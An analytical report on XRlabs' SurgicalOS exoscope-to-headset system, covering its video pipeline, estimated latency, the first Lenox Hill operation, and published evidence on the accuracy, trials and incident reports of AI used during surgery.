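XRlabs' *Building an ST 2110 Operator for NVIDIA Holoscan* (2026), a technical article from 10 March, begins with the exoscope. Its video travels over the operating room's network in ST 2110, a format from television broadcasting that sends pictures uncompressed. XRlabs chose it for image quality and predictable timing. The sample program in the article expects 4K video at 60 frames a second. At 2.5 bytes per pixel, the format's usual rate, one frame contains

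$$3840\times2160\times2.5\ \text{bytes}\approx20.7\ \text{MB}$$

and sixty of them a second come to about 10 gigabits, before counting a second picture for 3D. That is twice what the Jetson kit's ordinary network socket can take, although the kit also has a much faster port. XRlabs does not say whether the ORBEYE produces ST 2110 itself or whether a converter box sits between the exoscope and the network.

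The network splits each frame into roughly 14,000 packets. *ST 2110 Source Operator*, by Cleveley-Jones, documents the program that XRlabs wrote to reassemble them and released for other developers. Each packet carries a line number and a position within the line, which tell the program where its pixels belong. The program keeps three frames in memory and fills one while later steps read the completed ones. If the computer falls behind and loses packets, the picture tears. The program can then convert the colours from 10 bits per channel to 8, which reduces 1,024 levels of brightness to 256. That is normal for screens, but the conversion loses some of the fine detail that justified an uncompressed format.

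The published program may differ from the one used in the operating room. According to the article, the system assembled frames directly in the GPU's memory, but in the documentation, the program assembles them in ordinary memory and then copies them to the GPU's. The difference in speed is probably small on a Jetson, where the CPU and GPU share the same memory chips.

The next step is inference. XRlabs has said its software tracks instruments by computer vision but has not named the model. A common design segments each frame to find the pixels that belong to an instrument, estimates where its tip is, and links the tip to its position in the previous frame. The linking matters because even a detector that is right 99% of the time gets 2,160 frames wrong in an hour of video at 60 frames a second. The tracker can bridge scattered mistakes by assuming the tip kept moving as before, but if they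 all came in a row, perhaps because blood had covered the instrument, the software would lose track of it for 36 seconds.

XRlabs advises other developers to run slow AI inference separately from the display. If one operator feeds both the display and an AI model, a slow model can hold up the whole chain. Running them separately lets the surgeon see each frame as soon as it is ready, but any label drawn on the picture comes from a slightly older frame.

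The surgeon can use voice and gaze to tell the software what to do with the tracking. A speech model converts a spoken command, such as "centre on the suction", into an instruction. Maheshwari reports that two small AI models running on Jetson Thor, one for language and one for images and text, began answering in under 200 milliseconds while handling 16 requests at once. A delay of that length, about twelve video frames, is acceptable for a spoken request but far too long for following an instrument tip.

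Gaze is faster but ambiguous, because surgeons look at many things without wanting the camera to move there. Designers usually require a second signal, such as a word or a gesture, before the system acts. Users normally control Apple's Vision Pro headset through eye and hand tracking. *CARE* (Wang, 2025), a master's thesis on streaming surgical video to the Vision Pro, calls it the first commercial headset of its kind to work this way. XRlabs has not explained whether its gaze control uses the headset's own eye tracking, or how a surgeon confirms a command.

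The system then sends the picture to the headset wirelessly. XRlabs does not list compression among its steps, but the system almost certainly compresses the video, because the wireless link cannot reliably carry 10 gigabits a second and the XRlabs program has an output meant for video encoders. Nvidia compressed 4K video to 30 megabits a second, about a three-hundredth of the raw rate, in tests of its software for remote surgery.

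Wireless links lose packets, and there is no time to resend them. XRlabs therefore uses forward error correction, sending spare packets that the headset can use to rebuild missing ones. The settings in the sample program appear to add four spares to every twenty packets. The system also interleaves packets from different groups, so that a short burst of interference removes a few packets from several groups instead of many from one. Both measures make the picture more reliable but add some delay, since the headset has to wait for enough of a group to arrive.

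Finally, the headset shows each eye a separate view, so the surgeon sees the operation in depth, with any XRlabs overlays on top. The exoscope's usual monitor can keep running because XRlabs sends the video by multicast, which lets several devices receive the same stream. XRlabs's computer therefore does not have to sit between the camera and the monitor. If the headset failed, the surgeon could take it off and continue using the monitor. XRlabs emphasises that it preserves the surgeon's usual display, but it has not described testing what happens if the headset picture freezes during an operation.

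### How software could move the view of an unmodified exoscope

XRlabs wants SurgicalOS to frame and focus the picture automatically, but says it did not modify the ORBEYE. There are two ways to reconcile these statements.

One is digital cropping. The exoscope keeps filming the whole field in 4K and the software shows the surgeon only part of it, shifting that window as the instruments move. The exoscope never receives a command. A simple version moves the centre of the window, $c$, a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the instrument tip, $p$, with every new frame:

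$$c_{\text{new}}=c_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,(p-c_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the tip jumps 200 pixels to the right. After ten frames, a sixth of a second, the window has covered 65% of the distance, or 130 pixels. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the movement smoother and slower. Designers normally also leave a zone in the middle of the picture where the tip can move without shifting the window, because a view that followed every tremor would make someone wearing a headset feel sick.

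A cropped window half as wide and half as high as the full picture contains only a quarter of the pixels. The software cannot show anything outside the camera's field of view or change the focus, which depends on the lens. It can sharpen the edges in a blurred picture, but it cannot restore detail that the lens never captured.

The other way is to send commands to the exoscope through whatever control connection the manufacturer provides. XRlabs could then move the camera or refocus the lens without changing the hardware. This would be riskier, since a software fault could move the equipment or blur the picture on every screen in the room, including the monitor the surgeon would otherwise fall back on.

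XRlabs has not said which method it uses. The technical article describes video flowing from the exoscope to the Jetson to the headset, but no channel for sending commands back. That fits cropping, or a system that did not yet control the view at all. But the March release lists "focus control" among the functions the company intends to refine, and real focus control would need the second method. Probably, any automatic framing in early 2026 was digital and control of the lens was still a goal.

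### A delay budget

A surgeon who operates from a screen sees the instruments with a slight delay. XRlabs warns in its article that a tiny delay could affect how soon a surgeon notices a bleeding vessel, but it describes the delay in its own system only as "negligible perceived latency" and gives no figure in milliseconds.

A rough estimate is possible. Every value in this table is an assumption chosen to be reasonable for this kind of equipment.

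| Stage | Assumed delay | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | 17 ms | One frame at 60 frames a second |
| Inference | 15 ms | Slightly less than one frame, so the model keeps up |
| Streaming | 20 ms | Compression, wireless transfer and decompression |
| Display | 11 ms | One refresh of a headset running at 90 a second |
| Total | 63 ms | |

A hand moving at 100 mm per second travels $100\times0.063=6.3$ mm in that time, so the instrument on the display is about 6 mm behind the real one. That speed is fast for brain surgery, more like bringing an instrument into the field than dissecting a tumour. At 10 mm per second the gap is only 0.6 mm, but magnification makes it more visible. At the ORBEYE's maximum of 26 times, 0.6 mm of tissue covers about 16 mm of the monitor.

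If XRlabs runs inference separately, as it advises others to do, the picture doesn't have to wait for the AI. The delay falls to 48 ms, and the gap at 100 mm per second falls to 4.8 mm. The labels would trail the picture by another 15 ms, so a marker on the tip of an instrument moving at that speed would appear about 1.5 mm behind it. This is the better compromise for a surgeon, because a misplaced label is easier to ignore than a late picture.

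Measurements of similar systems suggest that the estimate is realistic, perhaps a little optimistic. In Nvidia's remote-surgery tests, the time from light entering the camera to light leaving the screen averaged 35.2 ms for ordinary high-definition video and 44.2 ms for 4K. Compressing and decompressing the video took 11 and 15 ms of those totals, respectively. The tests used a fast monitor, refreshing 240 times a second, and did not include an AI model. Adding 15 ms of inference to the 4K result gives 59 ms, and a slower headset display would add several more.

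Wang streamed high-definition video to a Vision Pro with delays of up to 71 ms, also without the inference step in the table. If that figure covers the entire path to the headset, adding inference in line would bring the maximum to 86 ms, during which the fast-moving hand would travel 8.6 mm. XRlabs may well do better with a purpose-built system, but it was sending 4K video, which is harder to stream.

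It is less clear how much delay a surgeon can tolerate. Nvidia treats delays under 50 ms as fast enough for safe remote surgery and mentions more than 1,000 procedures without a complication linked to delay, but it does not identify the hospitals or cite a study for either statement. Wang considers 71 ms acceptable for real-time surgical use. The estimated 63 ms would miss Nvidia's threshold but meet Wang's. Neither threshold comes from testing surgeons on XRlabs's system. A good experiment would compare surgeons' errors and times on the same delicate task at several delays, without telling them which delay they were working with.

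Variation in the delay also matters, not just the average. People can adapt to a steady lag, usually by moving more slowly, but a changing lag is harder to learn. XRlabs similarly found in the operating room that the delay had to stay stable while network conditions fluctuated. The company could measure both the average and the variation fairly easily by using a high-speed camera to film a flashing light and its image in the headset.

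### The operation at Lenox Hill

On 18 March 2026, at Nvidia's GTC conference in San Jose, California, XRlabs announced the first use of its live-video system in a patient. David Langer, who chairs neurosurgery at Lenox Hill Hospital in New York, performed the operation with Randy D'Amico, an assistant professor at the Zucker School of Medicine. They used the ORBEYE exoscope. A Jetson Thor analysed its video, and an Apple Vision Pro showed it in 3D.

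XRlabs called the operation the first in-human use of real-time physical AI with the ORBEYE and the first clinical deployment of Jetson Thor, and said it was believed to be the first documented use of an exoscope with physical AI in neurosurgery. These claims are narrow. The ORBEYE is one model of exoscope, Jetson Thor had been on general sale for less than seven months, and "physical AI" is a loosely defined marketing term. NeuroNews International's *XRlabs achieves first-in-human neurosurgical use of physical AI on Orbeye exoscope* attributes the claims to the company's release and adds no evidence. Surgeons had also operated through a Vision Pro before. TechRadar's *Safer, smarter, and more connected* describes cataract operations carried out with the headset, the first in October 2025 and hundreds since.

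The technical article of 10 March does not name the hospital but almost certainly describes the same operation. It reports a first-in-human neurosurgical procedure, lasting several hours, that used an exoscope, a Jetson Thor and a headset, with the surgeon operating directly from the headset view. This is the most informative thing XRlabs has said about the case. Keeping a live 3D picture steady for that long in a room full of other electronics is an engineering achievement. The picture was presumably usable, since the surgeon would otherwise have gone back to the monitor.

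The AI's role is harder to establish. In the release, XRlabs said the system enables instrument tracking, scene recognition and automation that responds to gaze and voice. But it also listed much the same functions among those it would "continue to refine", and did not say which ones the surgeons had used and which it was still building. The sample program in the technical article receives video, protects it against packet loss and displays it, but has no AI step. The article includes "real-time tool understanding" in a longer plan that eventually leads to "semi-autonomous behaviour".

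Langer's remarks are the best evidence that at least some of the AI was running. He said the combination of exoscope imaging, the Vision Pro, tool tracking and speech control "begins to approach the holy grail of ...". He also called the result "a meaningful leap forward" and said the technology had performed well under the demands of the operating room. As the head of a neurosurgery department, he is well placed to judge whether a new display is pleasant and practical to work with. But he was describing one operation in a company's press release, which does not state whether either surgeon has a financial interest in XRlabs. He also did not separate the benefit of the headset from that of the AI, and a surgeon could easily be very pleased with a large 3D picture even if its labels didn't help.

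XRlabs left out most of what another surgeon would want to know. It did not give the patient's diagnosis, the type of operation or its date. The company had already mentioned initial use in neurosurgery in January, so either this operation took place before then or the January statement referred to something else. It also did not report how often the software identified an instrument correctly, how long the picture was delayed, or how many times the surgeons had to override the software or return to the monitor. It gave no information on how the patient did afterwards and no comparison with a similar operation using the ORBEYE alone. Reporting the software's accuracy and delay would not identify the patient, though some of the other details might.

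Surgeons at the University of Southern California who tried the Vision Pro in limb-preservation surgery put its battery life at about two hours and disliked its bulk, which they compared to wearing ski goggles. They also found that wearers could not share what they were seeing. The exoscope's monitor would have solved the sharing problem at Lenox Hill, since everyone could still watch the unaltered picture. XRlabs did not say how it powered the headset through an operation of several hours, or whether the surgeon wore it throughout.

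According to a disclosure at the end of the release, Olympus, which makes the ORBEYE exoscope, did not develop, validate, certify or approve the XRlabs system and does not endorse it. The hospital used the exoscope as Olympus supplied it, and XRlabs takes responsibility for the design, regulatory compliance, risk management, cybersecurity and performance of everything it adds. Such disclaimers are common when one company builds on another's equipment, and this one is not a sign that Olympus found a fault.

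Any tests Olympus has done on the ORBEYE's picture apply to the exoscope and its own monitor, not to the picture after XRlabs has converted it, sent it over a wireless link and displayed it in a headset. XRlabs has to test that whole chain itself, and repeat the tests if Olympus changes the video output. Each additional scope it supports adds more combinations to test, which makes being "device-agnostic" expensive. Separate rules cover the use of an unapproved device in a patient. On that subject, XRlabs said in January only that clinicians were evaluating the system "under appropriate oversight".

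XRlabs plans to move from Jetson Thor to a related computer, IGX Thor, for wider use in hospitals. IGX Thor has a separate section of hardware for safety functions, and Nvidia offers up to ten years of software support, which matters for medical equipment that hospitals keep for a long time. The safety hardware is meant to catch faults in the computer, but it cannot detect when the AI mistakes a blood vessel for a nerve.

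As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published report of a second operation with SurgicalOS and no research paper on the first. Neither of XRlabs's March accounts of the surgery mentioned navigation data or scans, although Bipsiq lists both among the planned product's inputs. The system Langer used was therefore probably much simpler than the one the company intends to sell, and adding navigation would also introduce navigation errors.

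### A different use of the same headset in Pittsburgh

In the first half of 2026, Georgios Zenonos and Garret Choby used the Vision Pro in the pituitary operation described earlier, at UPMC Presbyterian Hospital in Pittsburgh. The software came from the University of Pittsburgh's Surreality Lab. Pitt Neurosurgery reported on 5 June that the lab had tested it in laboratory studies and then on cadavers before using it in a live operation. XRlabs has not described any cadaver work with SurgicalOS, although its simulations may have served some of the same purposes.

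The Pittsburgh team used the headset to show scans for reference, while the Lenox Hill team used it to show the operation itself. A CT scan that freezes for a second is a nuisance, and a 63 ms delay in turning it would hardly matter. But if the live view freezes while the surgeon is holding an instrument inside the brain, the surgeon cannot see what the instrument is touching. XRlabs has therefore taken on the harder task and needs stronger evidence of reliability, but it also has more to gain if the system works.

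Nvidia has also promoted the Pittsburgh work as "physical AI". At the AWE USA conference in June, David Chu of Nvidia presented the lab's platform as an example of AI moving from the screen into the physical world, according to Pitt Neurosurgery's *Surreality Lab Featured at AWE USA 2026* (2026). The reported operation, however, involved only viewing and adjusting images, which does not require AI to recognise anything in live video. The term evidently covers both this kind of image viewing and automatic instrument tracking, so it is a poor guide to what a surgical system can do.

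Pittsburgh's announcements contain no figures for accuracy, time saved or complications, so they are no more informative about results than XRlabs's. The lab faces similar commercial pressures, since two of its research fellows have founded a company, SymphonyMR, to take the software to other hospitals. By June the team had filed five patents and was negotiating seed investment.

Another Vision Pro product is already closer to routine use. eWeek's *Apple Vision Pro Helped Surgeons Perform a Hip Procedure* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised SportSuite Vision, an app from the equipment maker Stryker, on 17 July 2026, and that Mather, a surgeon at Duke, then used it in a hip operation. Mather valued being able to place the information he needed where he wanted it within the sterile field.

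## What trials and incident reports show about AI during operations

XRlabs has not published accuracy figures for SurgicalOS, so the best available guide is research on other systems that track instruments, recognise the stage of an operation or identify anatomy. Most of these studies used recorded video, and many were outside neurosurgery.

### Tracking instruments

Researchers score this task by comparing the software's labels with labels made by people. Sensitivity is the share of the instruments in view that the software finds. Precision is the share of its detections that are right. Software can raise its sensitivity by marking every shiny object as forceps, so many papers also give the F1 score, which penalises both kinds of mistake:

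$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of correct detections, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of misses.

For an early neurosurgery contest, described in *PitVis-2023 Challenge*, Das, Khan and colleagues (2024) gave research teams 25 labelled videos of pituitary operations and tested their models on eight more. The best F1 score, averaged over 19 classes so that rare instruments counted as much as common ones, was only 42%. The same team had scored 89% on five of the videos released to participants. Every video came from the same London hospital, so a change of hospital cannot explain the drop. Das and colleagues think the models had overfitted, meaning they had learned the few available pictures of each rare instrument too closely to recognise it in new ones. Some instruments are also hard for anyone to tell apart, such as a small Doppler probe and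 a glue applicator, which look identical in a still image.

Newer models would probably do better, and more training data helps a lot. *Real-time automatic detection of gynecological laparoscopic surgical instruments* used 265 videos from two centres, with 161,348 labelled instruments of 12 kinds. The model found 94.3% of the instruments in the test images, with an F1 score of 93.0%, while keeping up with video at 30 frames a second. It did worst on the suction and irrigation tube, at 85.4%. This weakness matters for neurosurgery because suction was one of the most common labels in the pituitary videos.

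A camera that follows the surgeon's work must also locate the tip of the instrument, which is harder than detecting the instrument itself. The review *Artificial intelligence–enhanced microsurgical training* includes one study that detected tools with 89.5% accuracy and another, using an older model, that detected instrument tips with 65.0% accuracy. The studies used different tasks and datasets, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much harder it is to locate tips.

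*Speak, Segment, Track, Navigate* (2026) describes a research system, similar to what XRlabs plans, for operations at the base of the skull. The surgeon gives a spoken command, and the software marks the instrument in the live video, tracks it and overlays guidance. Its developers compared the tracking with a commercial optical tracker, of the kind navigation systems already use, and concluded that video alone could give accurate guidance. XRlabs could run the same comparison on the ORBEYE.

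### Recognising the stage of an operation

The usual measure here is frame accuracy, the share of video frames that the software assigns to the right stage of the operation. *SurgicalMamba* (2026), which introduces one such model, follows the common practice of calculating accuracy for each video and then averaging the results, so long and short operations count equally.

Frame accuracy overstates the software's performance when one stage takes up most of an operation. If removing the tumour takes 70% of the operation, a program that labels every frame "removing the tumour" scores 70% without analysing the images. Researchers therefore often report sensitivity for each stage as well.

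Software can do well at the hospital where it was developed. *Streaming artificial intelligence for cross-centre analysis of robotic prostatectomy workflows* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, SKiT, trained and tested on 114 recordings of robot-assisted prostate removal from London, Milan and Beijing. The researchers trained a separate version for each city and tested it on other recordings from the same centre. Frame accuracy was between 87% and 93%. SKiT reads one frame a second and uses only the video up to that point. It processes each frame in about 10 milliseconds on a GPU, which is fast enough for live use.

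The steps of pituitary surgery are harder for AI to recognise because surgeons switch between them often and in no fixed order, and because they repeatedly take the endoscope out to clean it, which interrupts the video. In the contest that Das and colleagues ran, the best F1 score for recognising 12 steps was 61%.

### Identifying anatomy

For anatomy, researchers usually measure how far the area marked by the software, $A$, overlaps the area marked by an expert, $B$. There are two common versions:

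$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}\qquad \mathrm{Dice}=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

IoU stands for intersection over union. Both scores run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match, but Dice is higher for any partial overlap. If the software and the expert each mark 1,000 pixels and agree on 800, Dice is 0.80 and IoU is 0.67.

Olei, Sarwin and colleagues (2025), in *The AENEAS Project*, tested AI anatomy recognition on surgical microscope video. They labelled 5,307 frames from 78 operations on 76 patients. One surgeon in Zürich performed all the operations, reaching the base of the brain through the natural groove between the frontal and temporal lobes. The AI had to draw boxes around seven structures, which is easier than tracing their outlines. A box counted as correct if its IoU with the expert's box was at least 0.5, a loose standard that a box of the right size can meet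 even when it is off to one side by a third of its width.

The model found 75% of the labelled optic nerves, and 62% of the boxes it labelled as optic nerve were correct. For the internal carotid artery, which supplies much of the brain, the figures were 68% and 66%. It found only 10% of the olfactory nerves, which were among the structures with the fewest labels. It also tended to confuse neighbouring folds of the brain's surface, which look alike and differ mainly in position.

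Olei and colleagues call the results for the deep structures promising, which is fair for a first attempt with so little data. But the model missed almost a third of carotid arteries, which is far too many for a warning system, because a surgeon who saw no label might conclude that no artery was there.

Earlier work through an endoscope was easier because in pituitary surgery the endoscope travels down a narrow corridor, so structures appear in nearly the same order and from nearly the same angle every time. A microscope can be aimed from almost any direction, only a thin layer of tissue is in focus, and the light is weaker at depth. An exoscope also moves freely above the patient, so XRlabs probably faces much the same variety of viewpoints.

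Scores in other specialties are better but still far from perfect. *Artificial intelligence in esophageal cancer* reviews a 2026 model for robotic removal of the oesophagus that reached a Dice score of 0.72 across anatomy and instruments together. For a single structure, that corresponds to an IoU of about 0.56. The test set was 342 frames from one hospital, and the reviewers note that nobody has shown a reduction in complications.

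### Moving to another hospital or another camera

Liu and colleagues also tested how well models work on recordings from a new location by applying the Milan and Beijing models, without retraining, to the nine London test recordings.

| Model trained in | Frame accuracy at its own hospital | Frame accuracy on the London recordings |
|---|---|---|
| London | 92.95% | 92.95% |
| Milan | 87.14% | 72.27% |
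| Beijing | 89.35% | 62.66% |

On the same nine operations, the Milan model was 21 percentage points less accurate than the local London model, and the Beijing model was 30 points less accurate. Nine recordings is a small sample, but the top of each model's 95% interval (64% to 79% for Milan, 56% to 69% for Beijing) is still well below the London model's result.

One likely reason is that surgeons in the three cities do the steps of the operation in different orders. In 27 of 35 Beijing recordings, the surgeons dealt with the tip of the prostate and the veins in front of it before cutting across the front of the bladder neck. None of the London surgeons did. The Beijing model mislabelled 73% of London frames showing that cut as freeing the bladder, an earlier stage. Some of the loss may come from differences in labelling rather than from the model misreading the video, because London's scheme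 lacks two stages that the other hospitals use, so any prediction of those stages counted as an error.

The experiment also shows that quoting sensitivity alone can be misleading. The Beijing model recognised 97% of the frames in which London surgeons were freeing the bladder, but it applied the same label to so many other frames that it estimated 26 minutes for a stage that took 17.

Changes in equipment and experience can also reduce performance. *CPKD* (2025) tested a model for procedures that remove growths from the lining of the digestive tract, using 95 videos from two outside centres. Performance fell, which its developers attribute to differences in tools and levels of experience. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research on prostate surgery in which accuracy dropped when the surgeon or the model of robot changed. A neural network works from pixel values, so a new camera with different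 colours, sharpness or lighting changes its input even if a surgeon would hardly notice the difference.

Developers can recover some of the loss with a few labelled examples from the new hospital. *Recognizing Surgical Phases Anywhere* (2025) did this for gastric bypass videos from Bern. A simple adaptation gave an F1 score of 26%. Further adjustment to the new videos, together with a map of the usual order of steps, raised it to 45%, which is still poor. Liu and colleagues tried combining models instead. Averaging the predictions of the Milan and Beijing models raised accuracy on the London recordings to 75%, but the improvement over the Milan model alone was so small that it could be due to chance.

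XRlabs will therefore have to test SurgicalOS on each type of scope and at hospitals that supplied none of its training video. A good result at Lenox Hill would be weak evidence of how well the software performs in Ankara.

### Scattered errors and long ones

As with instrument tracking, a long run of wrong labels matters more than scattered ones. At 30 frames a second, software that labels 99.9% of frames correctly gets 108 of the 108,000 frames in an hour wrong. If those frames come in a row, the display is wrong for 3.6 seconds, long enough for a surgeon to read a label and act on it.

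Smoothing over time removes most of the scattered mistakes. One simple method takes a majority vote over the last five frames. If each frame is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the wrong frames all agree on the same wrong answer, the vote is wrong with probability

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}p^{\,j}(1-p)^{5-j}$$

A majority vote over five frames would raise accuracy from 90% to about 99% if the errors were independent, but they are not. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, and whatever misled the software in one, such as blood over a nerve, is usually still there in the next, so voting usually won't correct the error.

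Another method, threshold smoothing, changes the displayed stage only after the model has predicted the new one for several frames in a row. The team that came second at recognising steps in the pituitary contest required seven frames in a row. At 30 frames a second, that adds about a quarter of a second of delay, but a model that reads one frame a second would respond seven seconds late. A seven-second delay might be acceptable for telling a nurse which stage comes next, but it would make a warning about an artery useless.

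Frame accuracy does not distinguish scattered errors from long runs of errors, so Das and colleagues also used an edit score, based on how many insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn the predicted sequence of steps into the real one. A model that used only single frames had an F1 score of 40% but an edit score of 1%, because its predictions kept jumping between steps. The second-placed model, which also used earlier frames and smoothing, had an F1 score of 58% and an edit score of 49%.

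Smoothing cannot repair an error that lasts for minutes. In the London recordings, the stage in which surgeons separate the back of the bladder neck took 16 minutes on average, and the Beijing model recognised about two minutes of it. A map of the usual order of steps might help, but it also carries a risk. A surgeon may depart from the usual order because something has gone wrong, and software that relies on that order could be most confident at that point.

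### Trials with patients

The most relevant trial is under way in London. In May 2026, surgeons at the National Hospital for Neurology and Neurosurgery removed an 11 mm pituitary tumour from Rhys Hibbert, 48, who was at risk of going blind. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *London surgeons remove brain tumour in first AI-assisted operation of its kind* that an AI system analysed the live endoscope video and helped the team identify nerves and blood vessels, while the surgeons stayed in full control. The charity brainstrust names the National Institute for Health and Care Research and Google as funders.

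A statement republished by Human Progress calls the London operation the first use of AI to "support a neurosurgeon in real time during live surgery". XRlabs announced its Lenox Hill operation five months before the London announcement, so the claim is too broad if any of XRlabs's AI functions were running at Lenox Hill. The London team registered a trial with stated outcomes, which XRlabs does not appear to have done, and this matters more than which operation came first.

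Syfrah (2026) reproduces the registry record of what is almost certainly the same trial, although the record lists a planned start in June. The researchers intend to treat about six patients to find out whether the system works in practice, then 20 to 30 more to refine it and look at early safety. The trial has no comparison group. The main outcome is feasibility, which the team will judge through observation, questionnaires and interviews. The researchers will also record how accurate, stable and fast the output is, and whether it distracts the surgeon. They expect to finish collecting data on the main outcome in August 2028.

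The registry record describes the AI as a tablet display for trainee surgeons and nurses, not the lead surgeon. *UCL surgeons pioneer AI-aided brain tumour operation* (McElroy, 2026) reports that the technology gives feedback on next steps, but according to the registry the aim is to help the team anticipate them. The design is cautious, because if the software mislabels a nerve, the person holding the instrument may never see the label. It also means that the trial will reveal little about a system like SurgicalOS, which would show its output directly to the operating surgeon.

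Surgeons routinely remove pituitary tumours without AI, so nobody can tell from Hibbert's successful operation alone whether the AI protected his sight.

Some evidence from other specialties is more encouraging. *Intraoperative real-time recognition of dissectible layers by artificial intelligence* compared keyhole hernia repairs done with and without EUREKA α, a program that highlights anatomy on live video. The operations with AI were shorter and had no more complications. The researchers used propensity matching, which compares patients with similar recorded characteristics but cannot correct for unrecorded differences. Surgeons who took up the software later in their careers might also have become faster without it. Shorter operations save money and time under anaesthetic, but patients care more about pain, recurrence and injury.

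A London hospital has tried the Eureka system in bowel surgery too. In London North West University Healthcare NHS Trust's *Eureka moment for surgeon*, the surgeon Kapil Sahnan likened it to having an "extra arm", much like Langer's praise for the XRlabs system.

Many trials in this field are small. *The Integration of Artificial Intelligence into Robotic Cancer Surgery* discusses studies of AI during operations with 17, 20 and 169 patients. Even the largest could easily miss a change in how often a rare complication happens. If an injury happens in 1% of operations, fewer than two injuries would be expected among 169 patients, which is too few to show whether the risk had halved.

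Systems that answer questions or offer guidance are at an earlier stage. In *Surgical Copilot*, Remy describes a vision-language model, which takes images and text, for robotic prostate removal. The developers trained it on more than a million question-and-answer pairs and ran it on a computer in the operating room. It answered at most 83% of questions correctly.

Janus AI, from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, has a similar aim. It uses footage of previous robotic operations to give surgeons visual guidance in real time, according to *UAE researchers win award for AI tool that helps surgeons during operations* (Bardsley, 2026). It is unclear which operations the researchers have tested it on, or whether a surgeon has used it on a patient. The award suggests interest in the tool but doesn't show that it is accurate. A tool built on footage of robotic surgery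 would also need new tests before surgeons relied on it with an exoscope.

### Whether surgeons would catch the AI's mistakes

The case for AI assistance is that people also miss things. A tired surgeon can overlook a ureter, the tube from the kidney to the bladder, that software would have coloured in. *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy* (Ishibayashi, Inaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for stomach cancer surgery built from 67 videos and concludes that it helped surgeons make better decisions. Better decisions could plausibly lead to fewer injuries, but they are an intermediate measure.

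AI can also help with training. In a pilot study of *LungSurg*, a system for lung surgery, researchers randomly assigned 20 people to train with the software or by conventional methods. Those who used LungSurg identified 73% of anatomical structures correctly, compared with 63% in the other group. The published margins of error are about what 500 independent answers per group would give, but only ten people in each group supplied the answers, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

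The opposite danger is that surgeons follow the software when it is wrong. An average can hide this. Suppose surgeons identify a structure correctly 80% of the time on their own, and the AI is right in 90% of cases. With its help they reach 90% when it is right but fall to 40% when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy is then

$$0.9\times90\%+0.1\times40\%=85\%$$

A study that reported only the average would show a five-point improvement, but not that the surgeons' accuracy halved whenever the AI made a mistake. These numbers are invented, but researchers can measure the real ones by including cases in which the AI is wrong and reporting those results separately.

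In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, Ryu, Kamada and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 150 surgeons to watch recordings of bowel operations with or without EUREKA's highlighting. Three videos contained real injuries, some of which the original surgeons had missed, and two contained none. The videos without injuries help measure false alarms, which would increase along with the number of injuries caught if the software made surgeons suspicious of everything. The paper lists Anaut, the Tokyo company behind EUREKA, among its affiliations.

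Watching a recording is easier than operating, since the viewer has no instruments to control and no bleeding to stop. A test of over-reliance on SurgicalOS should therefore include a realistic simulated operation in which the software occasionally misplaces a label. XRlabs already builds simulated scenes to train its models, so it is well equipped to run such a test.

### The TruDi reports

Incident reports can reveal harms that small trials miss, but they are much harder to interpret. In February 2026 Reuters published an investigation of medical devices that use AI, available from Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Its main example was the TruDi Navigation System, which shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head.

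Acclarent, which then sold TruDi, added machine learning to the system in 2021, about three years after it went on sale. Before that, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, all of them unconfirmed. They describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most allegedly involved the system misinforming surgeons about the position of their instruments. In one case a surgeon punctured the base of the skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

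Marc Dean operated on both stroke patients, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, who are suing in Texas. According to a court filing, Ralph's lawyer said Dean's records showed that he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". If that is accurate, it would be a clear case of a surgeon trusting a display that was wrong. Fernihough's suit alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations. It found that Dean had received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi.

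Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the company in 2024, told Reuters that "there is no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between TruDi or its AI and the injuries. It said the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong.

Integra has a financial interest in saying so, but it is right about the limits of the reports. Reports rose from fewer than three a year (eight in three years) to about 25 a year (100 in roughly four years), about a ninefold increase, but nobody has published the number of operations in each period. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate of reports per operation did not change. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt people to report incidents they would once have ignored, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about the same event. But hospitals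 may not report every incident, so the true number could be higher.

Even an increase in the rate per operation would not show that the AI was responsible. TruDi's machine learning identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Most of the alleged errors concerned the position of instruments, which a navigation system normally calculates through registration and tracking, and both can go wrong without any AI. But the new software might have introduced a fault elsewhere in the system, or it might have mislabelled an artery, so that an instrument shown in the correct position looked safe when it was not.

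Reuters found the same ambiguity across other devices. At least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 concerned products on the FDA's list of devices that use AI, but only about 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Recalls are firmer evidence, because someone has identified a problem with the product. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

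To find out whether TruDi's AI made surgery more dangerous, investigators would need injury rates for operations with and without the AI features, for similar patients and surgeons. For each injury, they would also need a record of what the screen showed and where the instrument really was.

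## October 2026: the $8.4 million round

On 19 October 2026 XRlabs announced that it had raised $8.4 million in a seed round led by Playground Global, with Eka Ventures taking part. It also named Omar Ishrak, the former head of the device maker Medtronic, as chair of its board, and received computing time from the UK government's AI Research Resource.

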